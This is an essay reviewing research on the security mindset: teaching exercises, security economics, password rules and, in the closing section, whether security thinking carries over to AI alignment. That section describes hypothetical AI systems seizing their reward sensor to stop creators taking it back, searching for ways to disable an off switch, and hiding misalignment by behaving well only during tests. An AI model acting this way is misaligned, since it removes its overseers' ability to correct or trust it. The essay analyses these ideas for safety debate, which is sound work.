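Reference monitors, which check every attempt to use a file, are also useful for teaching. *Teaching the Security Mindset With Reference Monitors* (Cappos and Weiss, 2014) describes an exercise in which students write a small monitor in Python. In one version, the monitor must stop a program from putting the letters MZ, which mark an old type of executable, at the start of a file. The teachers supply a faulty example that refuses any attempt to write MZ there, but an attacker can get past it by writing Z in the second position and then M in the first.

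A better monitor has to keep a record of what the file already contains, because the rules forbid rereading the file before every write. Students often get this wrong. Some monitors use one record for all open files, so an attacker can corrupt the record by opening two. Others update the record even when a write fails. After handing in their monitors, students receive everyone else's and write programs to break them. In some classes they then repair their own.

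In earlier classes, other students could find a flaw in about 80 percent of the monitors. When Cappos and Weiss gave teachers at a summer workshop one evening to do the exercise, most of them made mistakes too.

In a class of about 70 at New York University (NYU), 57 students answered Cappos and Weiss's questions before the exercise and 38 answered them afterwards. The researchers could match both sets of answers for 34 students, 21 of whom had first chosen the wrong answer to a question about how a program reaches the operating system when there is a reference monitor. After the exercise, 16 of those 21 got it right, whereas guessing among the three answers would have produced about seven. This is good evidence that the students learned what a reference monitor does, but not evidence about the security mindset, which Cappos and Weiss said they hoped to test more directly later. The study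 also had no comparison group, and the students were attending lectures at the same time, so the lectures may explain some of the improvement.

### Are good attackers good defenders?

A year later, in *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?*, Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos (2015) used the same kind of exercise to compare students' attacks with their defences. The 75 students in an NYU security class wrote monitors that controlled who could read, overwrite or add to a file, and 61 of the monitors worked well enough to test. The students then submitted 325 valid attack programs, and the researchers ran every attack against all 61 monitors, for a total of 19,825 trials.

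The researchers scored each student's attacks by the share of monitors that at least one of the student's attacks defeated. The scores ranged from 23 to 92 percent. The most effective attacks targeted an assumption, such as the belief that a program would open only one file at a time. The researchers scored each monitor by the share of the 68 attackers who failed to beat it.

Hooshangi and colleagues concluded that students who defended well also attacked well, but that the converse was not true. This makes sense if few good defenders attacked badly but a number of good attackers had written weak monitors. It can't be a claim about correlation, which is the same in both directions.

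A simple explanation for this pattern is that the students wrote their monitors first, so those who had handled the difficult cases knew what to look for in other people's code. That would help them attack these particular monitors without making them better at finding flaws elsewhere. Hooshangi and colleagues suggested that teaching more defence might benefit students more than teaching more attack, but acknowledged that they hadn't shown causation. They also found that students who could break their own monitors had usually written poor ones, which was partly inevitable because nobody can break a sound monitor.

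Larger contests have produced a similar result. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which teams write a program to a specification, look for flaws in the other teams' programs, and then repair their own. In one contest, the programs were a cash machine and the bank it talked to. The first contest had 68 teams, made up of 156 entrants from an online course. Builders and breakers had separate scores and prizes, because the organizers didn't want to assume that people who are good at breaking systems are good at building them. The teams that had built successful programs were significantly better at finding security bugs in other teams' programs.

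The contests and the NYU class therefore both suggest that people who can build a secure program are likely to be good at attacking similar ones. Neither supports the common idea that learning to attack is enough to make someone a good designer. But contest entrants chose to take part, and nobody randomly assigned teams to build before they attacked, so stronger programmers may simply do better at both building and attacking.

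### What students do without any training

In *Do CS Undergraduates Show Evidence of a Security Mindset without Formal Coursework?*, Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee (2025) watched 15 computer science undergraduates work alone for an hour while thinking aloud, to learn what students bring to their first security class. Only two had taken a security-related course, which in both cases was cryptography.

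The students worked on a text adventure game that gives players a passcode when they stop, so they can resume from the same point later. In the students' version, the passcode was the name of the level, so a player could skip ahead by typing the name of a later one. The researchers told the students that players would try to cheat but didn't say how, then recorded what each student did.

| Behaviour | Students, out of 15 |
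|---|---|
| Described an attack or an attacker | 9 |
| Carried out an attack on the game | 8 |
| Pointed out a weakness in the game or in their own work | 7 |
| Described the task as being about security | 6 |
| Disguised the information in the passcode | 11 |
| Enforced the game's rules or added another defence | 9 |

Thirteen students showed some awareness of threats. One tried a later level's name as soon as he had read about cheating, and it worked. Another noticed almost at once that each level offered two health upgrades, so a player with six on the third level would be suspicious. Three students used a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed amount, and one of them guessed that it was "completely useless by most cryptographic standards".

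The other two students saw no threat. One saved the player's progress in a plain text file that anybody could edit. He also decided not to worry about running out of space, because there were "no crazy people" who would start a million games.

Jensen and colleagues concluded that students have the beginnings of a security mindset, incomplete and inconsistent, which teachers can build on with a few short exercises. Their study supports the claim that students have these beginnings, but they didn't test any teaching. They also deliberately counted attempts at security without judging whether the defences worked. The 15 students were volunteers from one university, and even if they had been a random sample, 13 of them attempting security would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 60 to 98 percent.

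Telling the students that players would cheat also removed much of the difficulty. Schneier became interested in the ant farm's order card without being warned about it. The study shows that most of these students could think of attacks once they knew there was an attacker, which is different from wondering whether there might be one. Even with the warning, nine students didn't describe the task as a security problem.

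### One mindset or several?

Arne Padmos went further than Percival in *Against Mindset* (2018). He found little evidence that a single security mindset exists, and proposed that people learn attitudes suited to their roles. Under this approach, a tester and a designer of login pages might need different training.

Schoenmakers and colleagues' interviews with 21 professionals partly support him. The interviews suggest that monitoring, investigating and evaluating develop in different ways, so a course that improves one may leave the others unchanged. Freund needed all three to find the back door in XZ Utils. But these activities are connected, and people in different roles may still share them.

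The 21 professionals mostly valued the mindset, but some described strain on their mental health, tension at work and harm to personal relationships. The group was unlikely to include people who had tried to acquire it and given up.

Researchers also define the security mindset differently. For Cappos and Weiss, it means thinking about how systems fail and how to make them fail. Hooshangi and colleagues consider writing secure code a stronger measure of it than breaking other people's code. Dutton (2017), in *Fostering a cyber security mindset*, wants ordinary computer users to have a security mindset, meaning that they take security into account in their everyday choices. A course could succeed by one definition and fail by the others. None of the studies tested the rarer skill that Yudkowsky's dialogue calls deep security.

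### What would settle the question?

Schneier's claim compares teaching technical knowledge with teaching a way of thinking, and none of these studies made that comparison. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) cites a review of cybersecurity education that found little rigorous evaluation of teaching methods. It also warns that students can overestimate their own security awareness, so asking them whether a course worked isn't enough.

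A decisive trial would assign students at random to one of two courses with the same number of hours. One group would write security reviews and attack each other's programs, while the other would study technical material such as cryptography and network protocols. Both would take the same tests before the course, just after it and a year later, on systems that neither course had covered:

- **Noticing.** Students would comment on the plan for an ordinary service, such as a parcel locker, without any mention of security. Markers who didn't know which course each student had taken would count the real flaws and the false alarms.
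- **Building.** Students would write a small program, and outsiders would try to break it.
- **Judging importance.** Students would rank a list of flaws by how much harm each could do, and the researchers would compare their rankings with those of experienced professionals.

If half of the technical group noticed a planted flaw, the trial would need about 170 students in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 65 percent in the other group, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Each group would be more than twice the size of the whole class in the NYU study. A third group could take a proof-based mathematics course for the same number of hours, which would test part of Percival's claim, although he recommended four years.

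Schneier would be right if the mindset course barely increased how many flaws students noticed while the technical course clearly taught its own subject. If both groups improved equally at noticing flaws, teachers could stop treating the mindset as separate from technical knowledge. If students noticed many more flaws in the unfamiliar systems, and still did a year later, that would be good evidence that teachers can train the habit. If they improved only when the instructions mentioned attackers, that would suggest they had learned to search on request, which most of Jensen and colleagues' volunteers could do without training.

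## When does security thinking cost more than it saves?

Someone who has learned to notice flaws everywhere still has to decide which ones are worth fixing. *Fostering a cyber security mindset* gives the example of universities that postponed wireless internet because their technicians thought it insecure. Economists and usability researchers have tried to work out when precautions like this do more harm than good, and who bears the burden.

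### The people who could prevent a loss often don't bear it

Ross Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. For example, when an American customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless until waves of fraud hit them. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

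Another example was home computers that attackers take over and use to flood websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian had pointed out that people might pay $100 to protect their own machines but wouldn't pay $1 to stop those machines from attacking Amazon. He wanted the networks that the traffic came from to bear the cost.

Software companies also have reasons to neglect security. The first product in a market often comes to dominate it, so it can be rational to sell a flawed version now and fix it later. Buyers can't easily tell a secure product from an insecure one, and Anderson compared this to George Akerlof's model of used cars. Suppose 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer the average, $2,000. The owners of good cars then refuse to sell, and the price falls to $1,000.

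In these cases there is too little security. The same reasoning predicts too much security when the people who write the rules don't spend time following them. An IT department that is blamed for every break-in, but not for the hours other staff lose to its rules, will tend to add more rules.

### How much is worth spending?

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, calculated how much a firm should spend on protecting a set of information, such as a list of customers. Their model uses four quantities:

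- *L* is the potential loss, which is the chance that somebody attacks multiplied by what a successful attack would cost.
- *v* is the vulnerability, the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more.
- *z* is the additional spending.
- *S*(*z*, *v*) is the chance that an attack succeeds after that spending.

A firm that spends nothing expects to lose *vL*. It should choose the *z* that gives the largest value of

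[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*,

which is the reduction in its expected loss minus what it spent.

Suppose a firm has a 40 percent chance of being attacked this year and a successful attack would cost it $1 million, so *L* is $400,000. Half of all attacks would succeed, so the firm expects to lose $200,000. In one of Gordon and Loeb's formulas, spending *z* dollars on security reduces the chance that an attack succeeds from *v* to *S* = *v* ÷ (1 + *z*/100,000), so the first $100,000 halves that chance.

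| Additional spending | Chance that an attack succeeds | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $20,000 | 42% | $166,667 | $186,667 |
| $41,421 | 35% | $141,421 | $182,843 |
| $100,000 | 25% | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| $200,000 | 17% | $66,667 | $266,667 |

The firm does best by spending $41,421, or 20.7 percent of the original expected loss. Spending $100,000 makes it much safer but leaves it no better off than spending nothing.

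Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad classes of formula, the best choice is always less than 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. The limit is easiest to derive for the second class, in which every extra dollar removes the same fraction *a* of the remaining risk. The best spending is then ln(*avL*) ÷ *a*. If *y* stands for *avL*, this is

ln(*y*) ÷ *y*

as a share of the expected loss. That share is largest when *y* = *e*, where it equals 1/*e*. In this class, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the firm may do best to spend nothing on it. For example, a firm can do little to protect the news that it is selling a division if many people have already heard it.

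Gordon and Loeb's model assumes that the firm cares only about its average loss, faces a single threat and can't make an attack less likely. It also assumes that the firm already has basic protection, so that even a little extra spending helps. They excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets.

The 37 percent limit also fails for other formulas. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson found one that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's general conditions and can justify spending nearly 50 percent of the expected loss. Relaxing a smoothness condition raised this to nearly 100 percent. For example, if each dollar removes the same amount of risk until $190,000 has removed all of it, a firm that expects to lose $200,000 should spend the whole $190,000. Willemson saw no reason to think that any formula in Gordon and Loeb's two classes describes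 a real threat. The 37 percent figure is therefore a rule of thumb for cases where each extra dollar reduces risk clearly less than the one before.

### A minute a day from everybody

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, counted users' time as well as money. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), he valued the time of 180 million American adults online at twice the minimum wage, or $14.50 an hour. At that rate, asking each of them for one minute a day, or about six hours a year, would cost $15.9 billion a year.

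Herley compared this with the harm done by phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to collect passwords. Users could avoid some of this harm by checking the address of every site they visit. He and a colleague had estimated the direct losses in the United States at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user. About 0.37 percent of users fell victim each year, and if each spent ten hours recovering, their time was worth another $96 million. A minute a day of checking addresses would therefore cost about 100 times as much as phishing, even if it prevented every case. Checking would save users time only if it took less than 0.36 seconds a day.

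The advice on spotting phishing addresses also kept growing, because each new trick required another rule. Phishers first used addresses made of numbers, then replaced the last letter of "PayPal" with the digit 1, then put PayPal's full address in front of their own. Banks refunded most victims, so a user who ignored the advice lost little. Herley also found no evidence that a browser's warning about a faulty security certificate had ever saved anyone from harm. Phishing sites mostly didn't use certificates, so they triggered no warning.

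Herley assumed the figure of a minute a day, and people don't always lose wages when they lose a minute. Phishers also stole the $60 million while some users were already being careful, and they would steal more if everybody stopped checking addresses. The comparison therefore shows that extra effort is poor value, not that existing caution is worthless. Even so, losses would have to grow a hundredfold to justify the minute. Herley agreed that most security advice has some benefit, and he ended his paper by noting that he isn't encouraging users to ignore it.

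### What people do with security they can't use

Saltzer and Schroeder made ease of use one of their design principles in 1975. Two studies from 1999 show what can happen when designers neglect it.

For *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Anne Adams and Angela Sasse collected 139 responses to an online questionnaire about passwords and interviewed 30 people at two companies. Half of the respondents wrote their passwords down in some form. People with many passwords linked them by a common element, and people who had to change theirs regularly found them harder to remember. Many users also didn't know what made a password strong or who might want to guess it. The study relied on self-reports and didn't count break-ins, so it shows that people evaded the rules but not how much harm this did. Adams and Sasse thought users needed better information about the risks, while Herley thought security specialists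 needed to be educated.

In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar tested PGP 5.0, a version of Zimmermann's email program with a well-regarded graphical interface. They asked 12 experienced email users to pretend they worked for a political campaign and had to send a secret message to their team. After 90 minutes, only four had signed and encrypted an email correctly, and three had accidentally sent the secret unencrypted. PGP's encryption worked, but it couldn't protect people who failed to use it. With so few participants, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 65 percent, but even 65 percent would be poor for a program meant to keep email secret.

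### Rules that nobody can refute

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains why useless security rules are rarely dropped. Suppose an expert says that a password must have at least eight characters to be secure. To prove him wrong, you would have to show that some shorter password will never be guessed. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a major online retailer for 15 years without trouble, but the expert can always reply that the attack hasn't happened yet.

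By contrast, one successful attack refutes a claim that a measure is *enough*. New attacks can therefore justify adding rules to the list, but no observation can justify removing one. A person who distrusts every assumption of safety is especially likely to keep unnecessary rules, since she has trained herself not to accept a lack of attacks as evidence.

Herley showed that following all the rules at once can be impossible. Remembering a different random 40-bit password for each of 100 accounts, and which account each belongs to, takes 4,525 bits, the same as memorizing 1,362 digits of pi. Conti and Caroland's students cheated to avoid memorizing 100 digits. Each rule may protect against some attack, and experts don't agree on which to drop. Herley cites a survey of 231 specialists who differed widely about which advice mattered most. In his slides for *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*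 (2016), he recalls a dispute over whether websites should hide passwords as people type them. Schneier agreed in June 2009 that they should stop, but wrote a week later that he had probably been wrong.

A weaker claim, that a rule *improves* security, is nearly as hard to test. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience unless a ship sinks. Herley suggests stating the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. "Lifeboats save lives when ships sink" could turn out to be false, so evidence can support it. Setting a time limit also helps. For example, a website can check the claim that thieves will break into 1 percent of accounts with short passwords within a year.

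### How the password rules changed

The history of password rules partly confirms Herley's argument. NIST's guideline from the 2000s gave passwords credit for mixing capitals, digits and symbols. Many organizations made such mixtures compulsory and forced people to change their passwords every few months. Herley observed that the assumptions behind the guideline's password measures couldn't be tested and, by the guideline's own account, had no empirical support.

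In 2017 NIST advised websites against requiring passwords to mix character types or be changed regularly. Lists of stolen passwords had shown that people respond to such rules predictably. Someone who wants to use "password" will choose "Password1" if the site requires a capital and a digit, and "Password1!" if it also requires a symbol. The current standard, revision 4 of SP 800-63B (2025), forbids both requirements, but websites must still require a change if there is evidence that somebody has stolen the password.

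Evidence can therefore get a rule removed if the rule rests on a claim specific enough to be disproved, in this case that mixing types of characters makes people's passwords hard to guess. But the revision also raised the minimum length from 8 characters to 15 when a password is the only protection.

NIST raised the minimum password length because thieves can steal the file of password hashes. At the login page, websites must stop an attacker after at most 100 wrong attempts in a row. With that limit, even a random six-digit PIN would give an attacker only a one in 10,000 chance of getting into a particular account. But an attacker who tried a million accounts could expect to get into about 100.

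The website now does most of the remaining work. It must check new passwords against a list of common and stolen ones, limit failed login attempts and store passwords as salted hashes. Users must choose a long password, and the site must let them use a password manager.

### Spies and ordinary criminals

*Mickens on Security* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a comic essay in which the computer scientist James Mickens makes a blunter case against elaborate precautions. "Basically, you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad," he wrote, referring to Israel's foreign intelligence agency. He argued that a good password and some suspicion of strange emails will probably protect you from an ordinary criminal, but that nothing will protect you from the Mossad, whose agents, he joked, will replace your phone with a phone-shaped piece of uranium.

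The joke is good advice for most individuals, but it leaves out a lot. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that encryption makes it expensive to spy on everybody at once, so agencies have to choose their targets. It isn't meant to stop an agency that is after you in particular. Another reader predicted that the distinction between criminals and intelligence agencies would blur, because former intelligence staff could sell their techniques to criminals, and agencies would attack private companies. In 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals using an attack tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. The Russian spies who altered Orion also put their back door into the systems of thousands of SolarWinds customers they had little interest in.

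### What the averages leave out

Calculations like Herley's and Gordon and Loeb's rely on average losses, which can hide a rare disaster. Suppose a firm worth $50 million runs a system with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a failure that does $1 billion of damage. There is a 99 percent chance that ten years of records will contain no such failure. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but the firm can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $50,000. By the 37 percent rule, it should spend at most about $18,000 a year on prevention. That limit is correct for the firm but far too low for the others who would bear the rest of the damage, which is Anderson's point about incentives.

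Attackers also adapt to whatever the defender leaves open, whereas Gordon and Loeb keep the chance of an attack fixed. Anderson imagined Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer, and Brian, who defends it. The software has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. Brian tests for 10 million hours and finds about 10,000, but the chance that Paddy's bug is among them is only 1 percent. (Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, which would take 100 million hours.)

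Brian puts in 10,000 times as much effort as Paddy and gets almost nothing for it. He would get much more if he could remove a whole class of bugs at once, perhaps with a better compiler, or make the critical part small enough to check completely. This is a good argument for redesigning systems rather than giving users more advice, which attackers can also adapt to, as the phishers did.

The third objection is that some systems can't be repaired after their first failure. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that claims of security should evolve through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. This works for a website, whose owner can change the code the day after a break-in. But NXP couldn't change the cards already in people's wallets, and a firm that goes bankrupt after its first disaster can't apply the lesson. Herley's test has the same limit, because it requires enough failures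 to compare people who took a precaution with people who didn't. He calculated that if an attack hits one user in a million each year, the comparison would probably need millions of users over several years.

### Which systems suit which argument?

The case against more precautions is strongest for systems with many users, small refundable losses, and enough incidents to measure. For example, every security rule at an online shop slows down all its customers, and the shop can drop a rule for half of them to see whether fraud rises.

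The security specialists' case is strongest when a single failure could do most of the harm, when attackers choose their targets, or when nobody can make repairs afterwards. A kernel that flies an aircraft and a cipher built into a billion cards are examples. Precautions in such systems are also often better value than they look. Herley noted that most of the cost of a formal proof is paid once, while a password rule takes effort from every user for as long as it lasts.

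A bank has both kinds of system. It can refund a customer who falls for a fake website, so it has little reason to ask millions of customers to spend a minute a day on security. It might not recover if someone took over the computer that records everyone's balances, so it can reasonably ask the few people who run that computer to spend much more.

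## Does the security mindset carry over to AI alignment?

Yudkowsky explained password files at length because he thinks alignment needs the same habits as computer security. He had already argued this in *AI safety mindset*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital that he and others last edited in August 2017, three months before MIRI published his dialogue. He acknowledged there that the problems differ, since an AI system that turns out as intended isn't an adversary. But he thought that to build such a system, developers must look for flaws in their own plans as hard as an attacker would.

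### Why Yudkowsky thinks the danger needs no enemy

The argument that runs through both texts has five steps:

1. Developers can't write down everything they want, so they build an AI system to score well on some measure of it.
2. The measure agrees with their intentions in the cases they have thought about, but not in every case.
3. A weak system considers few ways of scoring well, and its developers probably foresaw most of them. A strong system considers many more.
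4. Some of the ways that nobody foresaw score higher than anything the developers intended, and a system that looks for the highest score will choose one of those.
5. The system therefore ends up in states that ordinary testing would hardly ever reach, just as an attacker does when he works out a rare harmful input.

Suppose one plan in a million exploits a mistake in the measure and so scores higher than every plan that doesn't. The table shows the chance that a system will pick such a plan if it chooses the highest-scoring plan from a random sample.

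| Plans compared | Chance that the best plan is an exploit |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

Nobody in this example wants to cause harm. The developers could watch the system behave well while it compares a hundred plans, then give it more computing power and get the exploit almost every time. The figures are invented, and they apply only to a system that chooses plans by their score. Much of the later dispute is about whether trained AI systems choose plans this way.

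### Two goals that fail on paper

The central example on Arbital is AIXI, a mathematical design for a general intelligence by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI chooses the actions that will bring it the largest total reward, which it receives as a number through a sensor. Hutter imagined that its creators would control the reward and use it to train the system, as one trains a dog. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing the sensor and making sure that its creators could never take it back. In doing so, AIXI would be doing exactly what its definition requires. Yudkowsky compares Hutter to someone who expects people to paint SmartWater on their own valuables, and Hay to someone who thinks of painting it on a neighbour's.

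Yudkowsky's other example came from a talk by Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who thought that a system rewarded for getting better at compressing its sensory data would take up science and art. Scientific laws do compress observations, but the system could score well much more easily by building a device that encrypts an endless row of zeros and later reveals the key. The data looks random and can't be compressed until the key is revealed, when it shrinks to almost nothing.

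These examples show that the best way to satisfy a reasonable-sounding goal can be something its author would hate. Real systems may not behave this way, though. Both examples assume a system that pursues its stated goal perfectly, and nobody can run AIXI because it would need unlimited computing power.

### Three rules for building an AI

In the MIRI dialogue, Yudkowsky recalls discussing how to stop an AI system from improving itself too far while its operators were asleep. The other person thought it unlikely that a system would improve so fast. Yudkowsky replied that it shouldn't be a programmer's job to guess, and that code which hurts people if a certain speed turns out to be possible is the wrong code. He recommended three rules:

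- **Pause a system that improves too much.** The system measures its own improvement and stops at a fixed limit until a programmer has checked what happened. It then makes no difference whether the improvement took a month or a millisecond.
- **Allow only approved capabilities.** If the system discovers a new ability, it waits for an operator to say yes. The alternative, in which it carries on until somebody says no, assumes that the operator is watching and can react in time.
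- **Never run a search that would cause harm if it succeeded.** Suppose that a system keeps looking for a way to disable its off switch and hasn't found one. Yudkowsky would not be reassured by the failure. He thinks the developers have written a program that is trying to hurt them, and should write a different one.

The rule about approved capabilities is the 1975 principle of fail-safe defaults. It works well for an agent's tools but is much harder to apply to abilities inside a neural network, because developers can't list them. The pause also makes the measurement of improvement a trusted component. Yudkowsky accepts that the pause could fail through some other mistake, but he prefers that risk to a system that does harm even when it works as designed.

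The rule about searches is the most demanding. On Arbital, he turned it into a thought experiment called the Omni Test, which asks whether the AI would hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything. He compared an AI that fails the test to a space probe whose software would crash if seven planets lined up. NASA would fix the software without asking how likely the planets were to line up.

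He also explained why he wouldn't rely on locking up a dangerous AI. In his example, a builder writes a program that compares a 20-character password with the correct one and answers only "Yep" or "Nope". The builder proves that it can give no other answer, then puts the computer in a fortress behind 12 locks, with its own power supply and a single network cable. But the program compares one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so a guess that begins correctly takes slightly longer to reject. With 95 possible characters, there are about 3.6 × 10³⁹ passwords. An attacker who times the replies needs at most 95 guesses for each position, or 1,900 in total, though each must be repeated many times.

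Yudkowsky doubts that people could build defences they knew would hold against a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. He therefore wants the first line of defence to be an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone, with bunkers as a backup at most. Ordinary security engineers don't have this option, because they can't choose what attackers want.

### The merchant drones

Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), is about people who don't see the problem. Amber has invested in a company that raised $100 million to build drones that fly around poor countries buying and selling goods. She worries that somebody will trick the drones into giving away money. Mr Topaz, who heads the project, answers that of course nobody is going to program them to do that. He plans to think about security once a prototype works.

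Coral says that Topaz can imagine only how his system will work, and that nobody can add security to a finished product. Every part an attacker can reach, and every part those interact with, has to be robust from the start. She estimates that building it this way takes at least 50 percent longer or two extra years, whichever is less. The company needs a founder with the security mindset. An adviser won't help, because he would have to win an argument for every change he wanted.

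Amber replies that raising the chance of success from 0 to 10 percent would still be worth a lot. Coral answers that effort multiplies the odds instead of adding percentage points. She puts the odds against Topaz at 1,000,000:1 and thinks some tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000:1. The last column of the table shows the same fivefold improvement for other projects.

| Odds of failure to success | Chance of success | Chance after a fivefold improvement |
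|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000:1 | 0.0001% | 0.0005% |
| 17:3 | 15% | 47% |
| 1:1 | 50% | 83% |

The advice would have to improve Topaz's odds about 111,000-fold to give him a 10 percent chance. The arithmetic is right, but it depends on starting odds of a million to one, for which Coral offers no evidence. She also assumes that help multiplies the odds by a modest factor, but removing a project's one fatal flaw might improve its odds enormously.

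Readers of the dialogue disagreed about how hopeless such companies are. One asked why Coral didn't tell Topaz to offer $10 million for every demonstrated security hole. Another answered that companies with such bounties often refuse to pay for bugs that don't look serious to the person in charge. A third described a large medical equipment maker that had become reasonably good at security. It put one of its own developers in charge and sent him to hackers' conferences for some years, until he could tell good consultants from bad ones. This is a single anecdote, but it contradicts Coral's claim that a company without the mindset at the top can't acquire it.

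Coral refers to AI only indirectly, when she suggests that the same caution is necessary wherever a complex system faces "strong external or internal optimization pressures". The drones face external pressure from thieves. Internal pressure would come from the system itself, if it searched for ways to reach its own goals. Yudkowsky's later pessimism about alignment resembles Coral's about Topaz. Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity".

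### Does training produce an adversary?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, made the fullest objection in 2023. He argued that if the security mindset were useful for many kinds of problem, far more people would have had practice in it, and most people would not find it so unnatural.

Pope's main argument was that value alignment, the part of alignment concerned with training an AI to have good values, usually has no intelligent opponent. If a defence blocks 99 percent of new attacks, attackers soon learn to use only the remaining 1 percent, and the defence becomes almost useless. But an alignment technique that works 99 percent of the time keeps working that often, because the training process doesn't adapt to exploit its weaknesses. He considered such a technique very close to a full solution.

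The contrast is sound but limited. If companies used the technique to train 100 models, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being misaligned, the chance of at least one misaligned model would be 63 percent. The companies would then have to identify it, and a misaligned model may act as an opponent by trying to avoid detection. Suppose 10 of 100 models are misaligned and a test catches nine of them. Only one of the 91 models that pass is misaligned. But if the misaligned models can recognize the test and behave well until it is over, all 100 pass and the company still can't tell which are misaligned.

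Pope accepted that a misaligned AI would be an adversary that "thinks back", but argued that this doesn't make present research adversarial, because an AI that doesn't yet exist can't interfere with the training that might produce it. One reader replied that training searches through possible programs for one that scores well on the examples its developers chose. He considered the search itself neutral, but thought most choices of examples and scoring would produce a misaligned AI, so developers need the security mindset when they make those choices. Pope thought developers had already made enormous progress on stopping models from exploiting badly specified goals. He cited research on the language model RoBERTa, which relied on superficial patterns after a little training but learned to prefer rules of grammar after much more.

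The two men therefore agreed about who the adversary would be but not about how often training creates one. Neither had a measurement of that rate for systems more capable than the ones they could study.

A commenter on the Arbital page had already objected that Yudkowsky conflated two problems. In the first, developers optimize a system for a goal and dislike the result when it reaches that goal, as with AIXI. In the second, they get a system that pursues a different goal from the one they optimized for. The commenter thought it reasonable to assume that a system built to maximize something will do so very well, but much more speculative to assume that any impressive use of training may produce a hostile superintelligence. He also said the page asserted the similarity to security without defending it.

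The reply pointed to human evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who care about other things and need technical training even to understand what they were selected for. Pope rejected the comparison because evolution acts on genes, which set up the brain's learning process, while training acts directly on what a network has learned. In his view, a modern person likes ice cream because her own experience taught her to, which makes her a new system rather than an old one misbehaving in a new environment. His critics answered that this is how a system ends up with the wrong goal, because the examples that shaped the brain's rewards were consistent both with a taste for rich food in general and with a taste for the particular foods that were good for our ancestors.

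Pope also doubted that training a system toward a goal makes the system want that goal. Water tends to settle at the lowest level it can reach, but it doesn't dig out lake beds to get lower. He argued that language models likewise predict text without wanting to, and that the ones he knew showed no interest in making their future training data more predictable. If he is right, the table of plans doesn't describe these models. But he was writing about chatbots in 2023, and his argument covers the goal a model is trained on, not the goals that a user or developer later gives an agent.

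### Do neural networks break the way programs do?

Ordinary software is brittle. If you change one letter of a program's source code it will probably not compile, and a single flipped bit in the executable may crash it. Pope described how differently neural networks behave:

- Swapping two neighbouring layers of a language model does little damage.
- Researchers can train copies of a model on separate tasks, add up the changes to the weights, and get one model that is good at several of them.
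- They can join parts of different models without further training.
- Doubling a model's size or its training data usually works without any other adjustment, and larger models are often more robust.

Adding the salt in a password system after hashing instead of before makes the salt nearly useless. Pope concluded that machine learning is as strange in its own way as quantum mechanics, and that intuitions from other fields will mislead people.

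These results show that a network keeps its abilities when people disturb it at random. His critics replied that the dispute is about what the network does with those abilities. A rocket may tolerate a good deal of variation in its parts, but it won't reach the Moon if somebody doubles one of the numbers that steer it. They also pointed out that ChatGPT's flexibility hadn't made it safe, since users kept finding prompts that got past its rules. A system can easily withstand random changes and still fail on inputs chosen to break it.

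Others thought Pope had misunderstood the concept when he described the mindset as a bundle of intuitions from computer security that supposedly predict which alignment research will succeed. Schneier's essay begins with an ant farm and barely mentions programming. On this reading, the mindset is a habit of asking how a plan could fail, which is a reasonable question to ask about neural networks too. This defence succeeds, but it weakens the claim. Yudkowsky often uses the mindset to argue that alignment is as hard as building a secure operating system, and a habit of asking questions can't establish that.

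Pope's remaining example was parenting. He imagined a book on how to provably ensure that your children have exactly the goals you intend, and thought it would be terrible advice. A critic who lived with three small children answered that childproofing a house is a good example of the mindset, as is planning lessons with enough varied examples that pupils can't infer the wrong rule. The critic conceded that childproofing isn't necessarily about values, which were Pope's subject, but thought the lesson planning was. But teaching pupils the right rule is different from getting them to care about it.

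### Useful systems and secure ones

A computer-security specialist who had attacked and defended systems since 2000 wrote in *Security Mindset* that security doesn't happen by accident, and that the same is true of alignment. Whether this holds for AI depends on whether making AI useful also makes it safe. Alignment researcher Rohin Shah thought it largely would, because building something useful requires understanding how it works, and better understanding should make AI systems more likely to do what people want.

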